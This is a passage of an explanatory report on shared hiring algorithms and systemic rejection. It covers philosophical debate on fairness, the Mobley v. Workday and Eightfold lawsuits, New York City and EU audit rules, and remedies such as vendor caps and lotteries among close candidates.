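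Inconsistent scoring can reduce outcome homogenization while making decisions worse. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified and a shared model judges 80% of both qualified and unqualified applicants correctly. Three firms that use it all reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. Now suppose each firm separately replaces the model's verdict with a coin toss for a random 30% of applicants. Only 12.6% of qualified applicants are then rejected by all three firms, but each firm's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. If coin tosses replaced every verdict, the rate of rejection by all three firms would exactly match the rate expected from independent decisions, but accuracy would fall to 50%.

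Random scores create another way to game the system. If a product scores the same CV differently each time, an applicant can improve their chances by resubmitting it, unless the employer blocks repeat applications.

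## Is it unfair to be rejected by every firm?

A shared model may make no more mistakes than the recruiters it replaces, yet make them about the same people at every firm. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs those people. In 2022, Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman published the main argument that it does. Hedden and Raghavan have written the most detailed reply, and nobody seems to have published an answer yet.

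### Arbitrary rules at one firm and at every firm

Creel and Hellman begin by arguing that a firm doesn't wrong applicants merely by using an arbitrary hiring rule, since it has no duty to strangers to pursue its own interests efficiently. Suppose a manager interviews only applicants who wear purple shoelaces. This rule is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense because it does little to find the workers the firm wants. The manager would wrong applicants by rejecting them because of their race, or perhaps by advertising one set of criteria and using another, but the wrong would then be the discrimination or the broken promise rather than the arbitrariness.

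Models can learn arbitrary rules from coincidences in their training data. If the few Williams College graduates in a lender's data all happened to default, the model may learn to reject everyone who went there. Those graduates can borrow elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but if every lender uses it, they can't get credit at all.

Creel and Hellman argue that shutting people out of something as important as work or credit needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even help the firms. An accurate rule does help them, but Creel and Hellman think this benefit may not justify broad exclusion. They don't defend in detail the premise that broad exclusion is wrong, though they point out that it would be objectionable under many moral theories.

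Their argument doesn't require the victims to belong to a disadvantaged group. Creel later asked, in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), whether a model's quirks are unfair only if they correlate with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues in an unpublished manuscript that the harm of monoculture can't be reduced to discrimination. She could therefore object on behalf of the Williams graduates, whom discrimination law doesn't protect.

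*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as one of bottlenecks, narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Its aim is for many different people to have a range of opportunities. On this view, a shared model can be objectionable even if just as many people succeed, because everyone has to satisfy the same standard.

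The 2022 argument leaves it unclear who has acted wrongly. If one firm doesn't wrong applicants by choosing a bad model, then each of a hundred firms that chose it separately can make the same defence. Creel's manuscript avoids this problem by judging the whole system instead of each firm.

### What rejected applicants could object to

The manuscript relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds roughly that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise the argument, people whom a shared model screens out everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the number of people in this position, not just change who they are. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

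Creel uses "systemic exclusion" to mean being screened out everywhere, which earlier sections call systemic rejection. That is different from ending up without a job. In the earlier example, ten firms each screen out half of 1,000 applicants and hire one. Independent screens cut the number who never reach a recruiter from 500 to about one, but 990 people still end up without a job. An alternative system could therefore nearly eliminate systemic rejection, but it could only change who goes without a job, not how many do.

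Independent screens wouldn't necessarily take more of recruiters' time. In the example, each of the ten firms reads 500 applications under either system, for a total of 5,000. With independent screens, recruiters read 999 people's applications about five times each on average, instead of 500 people's applications ten times each. The main drawback would be any loss of accuracy from using separate models or adding randomness.

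Bommasani and colleagues raise a related complaint. Someone who applies to two employers might reasonably expect two separate evaluations. If the employers use the same model without saying so, the applicant may spend hours on a second application that can't succeed. Telling applicants about the shared model would largely answer this complaint, but it wouldn't help anyone the model had misjudged.

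### The runner-up and the number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan focus on who ends up with a job. They imagine that every firm hires straight from a full ranking of the candidates, with no separate screening stage. They reason that if such an extreme form of sharing does little harm, milder forms are probably harmless too.

Two of their replies appeared in earlier sections: the runner-up at one firm becomes the next firm's first choice, and sharing a model doesn't change how many people go without a job.

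Sharing a model need not increase each person's risk of being rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan show this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one after the other. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or a third. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. C goes without a job if the first firm ranks A or B first (four of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks the other of those two above C (three of its six). That happens in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is also a third.

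The same example can show what happens at the screening stage. Suppose each firm's model drops its lowest-ranked candidate, and a recruiter reads the other two applications before hiring in the order of the ranking. The same people get jobs as before, but the two systems differ in how many applications nobody reads:

| | Shared ranking | Separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| C gets no job | 2 of 6 (33%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
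| C gets no job and no recruiter reads C's application | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| C gets no job, but at least one recruiter reads C's application | 0 of 6 | 8 of 36 (22%) |

Creel thinks that C is better off in the last row than in the one above it, and Hedden and Raghavan mostly don't.

The calculation treats all rankings as equally likely, so it shows that sharing a model doesn't by itself raise an average candidate's risk, but not what happens to a good candidate. In the earlier market with ten firms and light-tailed, independent errors, 40% of strong applicants went without a place under a shared score, compared with 10% under separate scores. Hedden and Raghavan discuss this difference as a problem of accuracy, not of exclusion. Either way, the strong applicants who lose out have a serious complaint, and pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed doesn't answer it.

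The reply about the runner-up also works less well when firms use a cutoff. The figures given earlier imply that pymetrics recommends roughly 1,400 applicants for a typical position, far more than the employer could hire. The employer would fill its posts long before it considered anyone below the cutoff, so the reply applies to people who narrowly miss a job but not to those the model has screened out.

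However, on the same figures, a single recommendation seems to be worth little. If an employer has ten openings and 1,400 recommended applicants, each of them has on average a 0.7% chance of being hired, so someone who isn't recommended loses only that chance. If 100 such employers decided independently, an applicant recommended to all of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one job. An applicant whom a shared model screens out at all 100 loses that chance.

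Hedden and Raghavan's claim about the number of jobs also holds only if firms fill their vacancies. As the earlier sections on matching and credit showed, this is more plausible for large employers with many acceptable applicants than for lenders or small firms.

### Whether sharing shuts out whole groups

A shared model might also seem more likely to leave every member of a group without work. Suppose 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates. If the firms share a ranking, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the model ranks all ten members last. With separate models, it might seem that the group gets no jobs only if all 90 models rank its members last, which would be much less likely.

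Hedden and Raghavan show that this is a mistake. A candidate whom all 90 models rank second will still go without a job if each firm has a different favourite. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a particular group of ten candidates gets no jobs is about one in 17 trillion under either system.

The answer changes if we know something about the models. If every available model puts some group at the bottom, a shared model will certainly shut out a group, while separate models may leave each group some jobs. If no available model is that biased, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but separate models still could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

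However, the biases researchers have measured are much milder. The post-trained language models in Bone and colleagues' experiment chose older applicants nearly 6 percentage points less often than younger ones, but they didn't put every older applicant last. The number of firms with a bias of this size matters, because older applicants can escape it only if some firms' models don't penalise age. Examples in which a group gets no jobs at all don't address this problem.

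### Chances and unequal merit

Creel might also argue that separate models are fairer because they give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan report that she counts applicants as having a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. They object that an applicant whom a model screens out still had a chance before applying, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season started.

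This seems right about a single job. But someone who applies to ten firms with the same model and cutoff has only one chance to pass the screen, whereas they would have several if the firms used different models.

Hedden and Raghavan then return to hiring by full rankings. They argue that separate models leave nothing to chance if the models and the order in which firms hire are fixed. This answers the worry that a shared model gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate models give most people something in between. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them A, C, B. A and C get jobs if the first firm hires first, and A and B get them if the second does. So B and C have intermediate chances only if nobody knows which firm will go first. A shared model can also include randomness.

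The philosopher John Broome offers a reason to care about such chances. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires choosing between people at random. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains the theory Broome later developed. According to this theory, people have a claim to a good if someone owes it to them, as parents owe their children attention. People's claims should be satisfied, and fairness separately requires that they be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

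Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. A lottery is fairer than picking one, because it at least gives them equal chances. Giving the drug to neither would be perfectly fair, since it would treat them equally, but a doctor should still give it to one of them.

Because there are two requirements, the fixed number of jobs doesn't determine whether a hiring system is fair. Two systems may provide the same number of jobs but differ in how well people's prospects match their claims.

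Hedden and Raghavan object that job applicants, unlike the two patients, differ in merit and so have unequal claims. Broome thinks people with unequal claims should still have chances in proportion to those claims. He finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker than another's should have no chance at all. Hedden and Raghavan think Broome's view is far from obvious, and suggest that fairness may only require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

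They add that even if Broome is right, a shared model may come closer to the fair distribution. Suppose two applicants for one job should have chances of 90% and 10%. A system that gives them 100% and 0% is closer to those chances than one that gives them 50% each.

But that example depends on a large difference in merit. If the fair chances were 55% and 45%, giving each applicant a 50% chance would be much closer to fair than always choosing the stronger one. Always choosing the stronger applicant is closer to fair than an even lottery only if that applicant's fair chance is above 75%, which means a claim more than three times as strong as the other's. The model also has to identify the stronger applicant correctly. Hedden and Raghavan's reply therefore works well when a model separates clearly qualified people from clearly unqualified ones, but badly when small differences in score decide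 between many nearly equal applicants.

Broome's theory may not help Creel much either, because it covers only what people are owed. If a firm owes applicants as little as Creel and Hellman suggest, it probably doesn't owe each applicant a chance at its jobs. Applicants could still have a claim against society to fair access to work, a claim that fits better with Creel's decision to judge the system as a whole.

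### Whether the same people lose every year

Even if the number of people without jobs stays the same, a shared model might keep leaving out the same people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible model would respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work. When a shared ranking puts someone new at the bottom, that person is left without a job instead of the person who was there before.

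When firms rank candidates separately, changes in the rankings can affect who gets hired less than when firms share one ranking. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B doesn't get a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they again hire A and C.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that if separate models together select people more accurately, they may select the same people more consistently. The earlier market with equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, and places for half of them, illustrates this. Suppose everyone reapplies each year for five years:

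| | All applicants without a place in all five years | Strong applicants without a place in all five years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared score, new errors each year | 4% | 1% |
| Shared score, same errors each year | 50% | 40% |
| 25 firms with separate scores, new errors each year | 49% | almost none |
| 25 firms with separate scores, same errors each year | 50% | 0.4% |

If errors change from year to year, a shared score spreads unemployment much more evenly than separate scores do. If errors persist, both systems leave the same number of people permanently without a job, but under the shared score many more of them are strong applicants. Errors could easily persist when a model scores a largely unchanged résumé each year.

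In their confidence in sensible models, Hedden and Raghavan also overlook that people need a job before they can have a recent record of performance at work. If a model rewards recent experience, someone it wrongly rejects one year will look worse the next. Bommasani and colleagues cite research, including a field experiment published in 2013, indicating that longer unemployment makes future interviews less likely. They also cite evidence that unemployment can use up people's savings and damage their health, and warn that repeated rejection may lead some to stop looking for work.

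This evidence makes it more important who goes without a job, and for how long. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 one-year jobs every year for five years. Ten people miss out each year, so total unemployment is 50 person-years. If the same ten miss out every time, each of them is out of work for all five years. If the ten are chosen at random each year, about 41 people are out of work at least once, and almost nobody is out of work for all five years. If each additional year out of work does more damage than the last, the first pattern is worse even though total unemployment is the same.

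However, human recruiters and employers with separate models may also hold a long employment gap against an applicant. The research therefore strengthens the objection to shutting the same people out for years, but it doesn't show that shared models are more likely to do this.

### Whether it matters if a human reads the application

Suppose a second system gives jobs to exactly the same people as the first, but recruiters read more applicants' materials. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this could have some value. People who learn that they passed a screen may gain confidence, and those who get an interview gain practice. Human consideration might also be good in itself, though they say Creel is officially neutral on whether it is. If it is, there is a case for spreading it more evenly, since a tenth reading of one person's application probably does less good than a first reading of someone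 else's. But in most cases they see little or no benefit to someone who gets neither an interview nor the job, particularly if that person never learns that a recruiter read the application.

Surveys suggest that many people want humans to make hiring decisions. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), 75.8% of participants found it at least somewhat acceptable for a human to decide on job applications, while 44.3% said the same of an automated system. The gap was similar for mortgages, at 72.5% and 46.2%. There was almost no gap for insurance, with 49% accepting human decisions and 48% accepting automated ones.

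The participants judged who should make the decision, not whether a rejected applicant benefits from having had a human reader. Some may have expected a person to decide more accurately or notice something a model would miss. The insurance result fits this explanation, because people who valued human attention for its own sake would probably want it there too. If applicants mainly want a better decision, a recruiter who glances at a résumé and agrees with the model's score gives them very little.

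## Lawsuits and audit rules for hiring vendors

In the United States, someone rejected at every firm by a shared model usually has no discrimination claim unless a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability is involved. Kyle Behm's father could file complaints because his son had bipolar disorder. The Williams College graduates in Creel and Hellman's example would have no such claim.

### One employer and one job at a time

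US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. In disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral screens out a protected group at a higher rate, and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Most claims against screening models allege disparate impact, because the applicant doesn't have to prove intent.

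Bommasani and colleagues point out that federal guidelines measure disparate impact job by job, so the results can't show what happens to one applicant across several employers. Each firm can reject the same share of every group even when all the firms reject the same people, as in the earlier example of two models and four people.

A shared model can also repeat a modest gap between groups at every firm. Suppose ten firms share a model that passes 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.83, above the usual warning threshold of 0.8, but 50% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants fail at all ten firms. If the firms made independent decisions with the same pass rates, those figures would be about 0.1% and 0.01%.

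An employer sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether the people it rejects are also being rejected elsewhere. The vendor sometimes can, as pymetrics could with its applicant IDs. The law firm CMS argues in *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026) that accountability rules focused on individual employers are poorly suited to this problem. That seems right, although CMS overstates the pymetrics study when it describes the same candidates as being rejected everywhere. In the study, 4% of people who made ten applications were rejected every time.

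### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case against a vendor began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday. Judge Rita Lin (2024) summarised his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* when she decided whether the case could go ahead. Mobley alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's platform, and that all of them turned him down. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing contract work with allegedly the same requirements. Another employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Some applications included a personality test or other assessment, and he argues that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these. His complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics.

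A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they may seem. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to a job and every employer decided independently, about 13% of people would still be rejected all 100 times. The rejection in the middle of the night is better evidence of automation, but a simple filter for a required qualification could work just as quickly. At this stage, the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so its ruling doesn't establish what the software did.

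Workday argued that federal discrimination law didn't cover it because it only supplied software. The relevant statutes apply to employment agencies and employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent, because employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. She rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency. She let his disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he hadn't adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way.

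The ruling on agency is important for shared models because it allows applicants to sue the vendor that all the employers use. Otherwise, someone rejected by 100 employers might need to file 100 lawsuits, and many of those employers would have too few applicants to reveal a statistical disparity.

On 16 May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Workday then argued that applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The judge rejected that argument in March 2026, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

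In June 2026, she also ruled that California's discrimination law could protect applicants for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The same ruling let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability, but the claim is open only to people whose gaps relate to a disability. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false and said its technology considers only job qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

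### Whether one lawsuit can cover hundreds of employers

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the collective. Its members would then have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

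Workday in effect denies that its customers form a monoculture. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which describe the three features at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday again argues that customers decide whether to switch these features on. It adds that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of people in the collective.

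If the features produced similar results at many employers, the plaintiffs could more easily argue that the same practice harmed them all. Evidence of outcome homogenization could therefore help keep the plaintiffs together in one case. To win, they would still have to show that the practice disadvantaged a protected group.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail anyway, so this doesn't show that the features made no difference. The relevant evidence is how often people failed in each group and whether the same people failed repeatedly.

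Still, if the evidence in *Mobley* links applicants' results across employers, an expert could use these two groups to make the comparison that the pymetrics study lacked, which could reveal systemic rejection. The plaintiffs have no legal need to make that comparison, so Workday could lose the case without anyone having measured systemic rejection. Workday also says the data it handed over doesn't include applicants' ages, and a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege may protect some of the company's own bias tests, though not the facts about how its tools performed.

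### Eightfold and the right to correct a file

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold in January 2026, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that also governs credit files. The Act covers reports on people's character, reputation or personal characteristics that employers use to decide whether to hire them. A claim under the Act doesn't require the applicants to prove discrimination. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, is one of their lawyers.

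Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes how Eightfold's score works. The model compares the applicant's skills and previous job titles with the opening, estimates which job titles might come next, and compares the applicant with strong performers in the role. It combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Eightfold trained the model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The score depends on the job, so two employers may receive different scores for the same person. But the complaint alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it again when they apply elsewhere, which would make the underlying profile a component that employers share.

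If the applicants win, employers would have to tell people in a separate document that they were obtaining a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, employers would have to send that person a copy and allow time to dispute it. Eightfold would have to investigate disputed information and correct any errors. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each, plus any punitive damages.

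Suppose Priya's Eightfold profile wrongly shows that she left her last job three years ago. At present she may never find out, and the error could lower her score with every client that uses the profile. If she had a right to see and correct the profile, she could fix the mistake once, as Dana could with her credit files. But if the profile is accurate and the model gives too much weight to a career break, Priya has no factual error to dispute, and the law would help her less.

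Priya's right to see the score itself would also be limited. The Act generally lets people see their files on request, but this right doesn't cover "risk scores" and other predictors. Whether that exemption includes a match score is debatable. She would have a stronger claim when an employer was about to reject her, because the employer would then have to give her a copy of the report it had used.

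Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies gathering data in the way the complaint alleges, and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide. A federal judge heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its survey.

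Part of the dispute concerns the use of data from many sources. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that a vendor could fall under the Act if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including its other customers. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the court can still read the statute the same way. On that reading, the Act would cover vendors that pool data across employers but might not cover a vendor that serves each client using only that client's data.

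Credit-reporting law could help people discover that one vendor has screened them repeatedly. Anyone can ask a consumer reporting agency who has obtained a report on them for employment purposes in the past two years, and the agency must answer. Priya could therefore learn that eight of the ten employers that rejected her had received reports from Eightfold. She would not learn whether they rejected her because of those reports, and nobody would have to calculate how many other applicants were in the same position.

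### New York City's audit rule

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it could not test the main age claim in *Mobley*. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

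A vendor can commission one audit that combines data from many employers. An employer may rely on it if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This is cheaper than a separate audit for each client, and it gives small employers a result their own records couldn't support. But the combined figures can hide disparities at individual positions, as they did at pymetrics.

The pooled data could in principle reveal systemic rejection because it combines several employers' results. Each applicant would need an anonymous ID so that an auditor could find people who had applied more than once and compare their rejections with the independence baseline. The law doesn't require this. Auditors calculate selection rates for groups, and ten rejections of one person affect those rates as much as one rejection each for ten people in the same group.

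Compliance has been hard to measure even for the tests that the law does require. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports at 18 and notices to applicants at 13. The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

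In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had also misrouted complaints. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January 2026, the department has started its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement should produce more published audits, but they will still not measure repeated rejection.

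### State and European rules

Other US states have mostly chosen notices and general bans on discrimination over compulsory audits. Epstein Becker Green gives these main requirements and start dates:

| State | Main requirement for hiring tools | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discrimination law applies to automated tools; agencies may consider whether anyone tested them for bias | 1 October 2025 |
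| California | Privacy rules require disclosures and either an opt-out or a documented reason for an exception | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Employers must not discriminate through AI and must tell applicants they use it | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas | Employers must not use AI with intent to discriminate | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | Employers must give notices and disclosures about automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |
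| Connecticut | Employers must tell applicants about automated tools that interact with them | 1 October 2027 |

Colorado's original 2024 law would have required employers to assess risks and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, and a court suspended enforcement in April. In May, Colorado replaced the law with the narrower version in the table.

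California's discrimination rules may also apply directly to vendors, because the state can treat them as employers' agents (Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*). This supports the approach in *Mobley*, but the rules still require a link to a protected trait.

None of these states requires anyone to track an applicant's results at several employers. Connecticut's law comes closest to giving applicants useful information, since Epstein Becker Green advises employers to include the tool's trade name in their notices. An applicant who kept these notices could see whether several employers used the same product, but not whether they used the same model. Illinois proposed a similar requirement to name the product and its developer but withdrew the draft in June 2026.

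The European Union's AI Act classifies tools that screen job applicants as high-risk. Vendors must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and monitor their products after release. Employers must tell applicants that the tool is in use and assign people to oversee it. People can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

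The Act puts duties on the vendor, which is best placed to see repeated rejection. A vendor that monitored its product across all clients could calculate how often the same people failed. But the Act doesn't specify that measure, and a vendor could meet its duties by checking each system separately for accuracy and bias. It also doesn't limit how much of the market one vendor may serve, though there are proposals for such a cap.

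### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued in a memo that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Mills reports that fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and that they can enforce it under their own states' laws.

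An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits such as *Mobley* can continue. But these suits depend on applicants knowing or suspecting that a model screened them, and on lawyers willing to sue a large vendor. A separate order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The task force set up to do this had not sued any state when Epstein Becker Green wrote its survey. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would leave states free to regulate the use of AI in hiring.

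For systemic rejection, the main loss is probably the EEOC's ability to notice patterns across employers. Behm's father sent all seven of his complaints to the EEOC, which could compare the companies' tests and demand their records. The agency never routinely measured how often the same person failed everywhere, but it could investigate several employers that used one vendor without waiting for a rejected applicant to discover the connection.

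## Would more models, random selection or a pooled score help?

The most direct remedy is a legal limit on the share of a market one vendor may serve. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) proposes making it illegal for one company or its algorithms to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. If the vendors' models were unrelated, a 20% cap in the earlier example of ten firms (five vendors with two clients each) would leave about 3% of applicants rejected everywhere, compared with 25% under a 50% cap (two vendors with five clients each).

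Creel and Hellman doubt that a cap would be enough, because rival vendors may train their models on the same data. They point to ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs that many teams have used to train image-recognition models. Models from different teams developed the same quirks, such as relying on background texture. With high confidence, these models labelled a squirrel leaning on a wet stone as a sea lion, and a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair as a manhole cover. Creel and Hellman expect more shared quirks in other fields, where good data cost more to collect. In hiring and lending, the law may also restrict which data vendors can use.

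A cap on vendors could also fail to limit reliance on the same model. Pymetrics would count as one vendor although it used 555 models, while ten small vendors could all send résumés to the same language model and count as ten. A cap on the use of any one base model would address the problem more directly, but a regulator would have to know which base model each product uses, and vendors disclose little about that.

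Using different suppliers probably helps. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, most systemic rejection disappeared when firms used different language models instead of sharing one. However, some firms may then have to use a less accurate product.

### Counting outcomes instead of vendors

Jain and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pluralism* argues more broadly for many routes to opportunity. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a society gives everything worth having to its warriors and selects them by a contest at age 16. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin argues that giving every child the same training wouldn't be enough, because someone with a talent for writing or craft would still have no way to succeed. He judges a bottleneck's severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it excludes people. A screening model is a severe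 bottleneck in both respects if most employers in a field use it and none of them will consider anyone it rejects.

Jain and colleagues argue that variety in model components, criteria, procedures or decision-makers matters only if it gives many different people a chance at opportunities they value. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives good lives to 99% of people and leaves out a different 1% each year. That society would meet their standard. Having ten vendors would not meet it if their models all admitted the same people.

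Jain and colleagues want the EEOC to measure who gets rejected across a whole job sector, which no single employer can see, though the agency has since been retreating from disparate-impact cases. They also suggest competition authorities could step in when direct competitors use the same hiring algorithm, and cite lawsuits accusing landlords of fixing rents through shared pricing software.

Employers could create some variety with little downside if each screened for what it actually wants. If one firm gives weight to local applicants and another to particular skills, their models will reject different people, and each firm may get better hires by its own standards.

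### Equally accurate models that disagree

Firms that want the same thing might still be able to use different models without losing accuracy. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) discuss how equally accurate models can judge the same person differently. Creel and Hellman give the example of 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman recommend that employers keep a set of such models and draw one at random for each decision, so that both Alice and Juan get interviews at some firms.

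How much this helps depends on how often equally good models disagree. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with partly synthetic records based on a hospital's patients. In one test, a care programme had places for 250 of 1,000 patients, and about 320 were qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers produced roughly a thousand equally good models by each of four methods: varying the features, varying the training sample, changing the order of the data, and adjusting a finished model's parameters.

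Any two models made by the same method gave the same result for 95% to 99% of patients. Since about 88% of the patients a model selected were qualified, a single model turned away roughly 100 of the 320 qualified patients, or 32%. Depending on the method, every model turned away the same 10% to 30% of qualified patients. Varying the features or training samples left the fewest qualified patients turned away by every model. Reordering the data or adjusting parameters produced many models that made mostly the same decisions.

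*Allocation Multiplicity* compares these results with all possible selections of 250 patients that include just as many qualified ones. Two such selections drawn at random would agree on only 80% of patients. But a hospital would need to know already who was qualified to draw from those selections, so the 80% is achievable only in hindsight. The test also understates how much real vendors' models might differ, because all the models were trained on one hospital's records and predicted the same outcome.

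Drawing a model at random also has a legal drawback. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the drawn model may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models. US employers may have a duty to look for the least discriminatory one.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead proposes reducing disagreement by reconciling equally good models, starting with the pairs that disagree most. This could make an applicant's result depend less on which model a firm happened to choose, but if rival vendors reconciled their models with one another, more people would get the same answer everywhere. Disagreement may also matter less when a human makes the final decision, though there has been very little evidence on this from real decisions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty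 Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

### Lotteries among close candidates

Firms can also keep a shared model and choose at random among applicants with similar scores, but each firm has to make its own draw. An applicant with a 30% chance in each of ten separate lotteries loses all of them 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). If the firms share one draw, the applicant loses all of them 70% of the time. The applicant wins three lotteries on average in both cases, but with a shared draw the applicant wins either all ten or none. A vendor that built a lottery into its model would therefore have to draw again for each client.

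In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) use Broome's theory of fairness to argue for lotteries weighted by the strength of each applicant's claim. They adapt an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker to a case where two patients need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other has a 1% chance. It would seem very unfair to the first patient if the second won a weighted lottery.

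Their answer is a partial lottery, which leaves the clearest cases alone. Suppose ten firms use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each has time for 20 interviews. Each firm interviews the top ten and holds its own lottery for the other ten interviews among the next 20 applicants. To keep the numbers simple, all 20 have the same chance, 50%:

| Rank on the shared model | Interviews without a lottery | Average interviews with ten separate lotteries |
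|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 |
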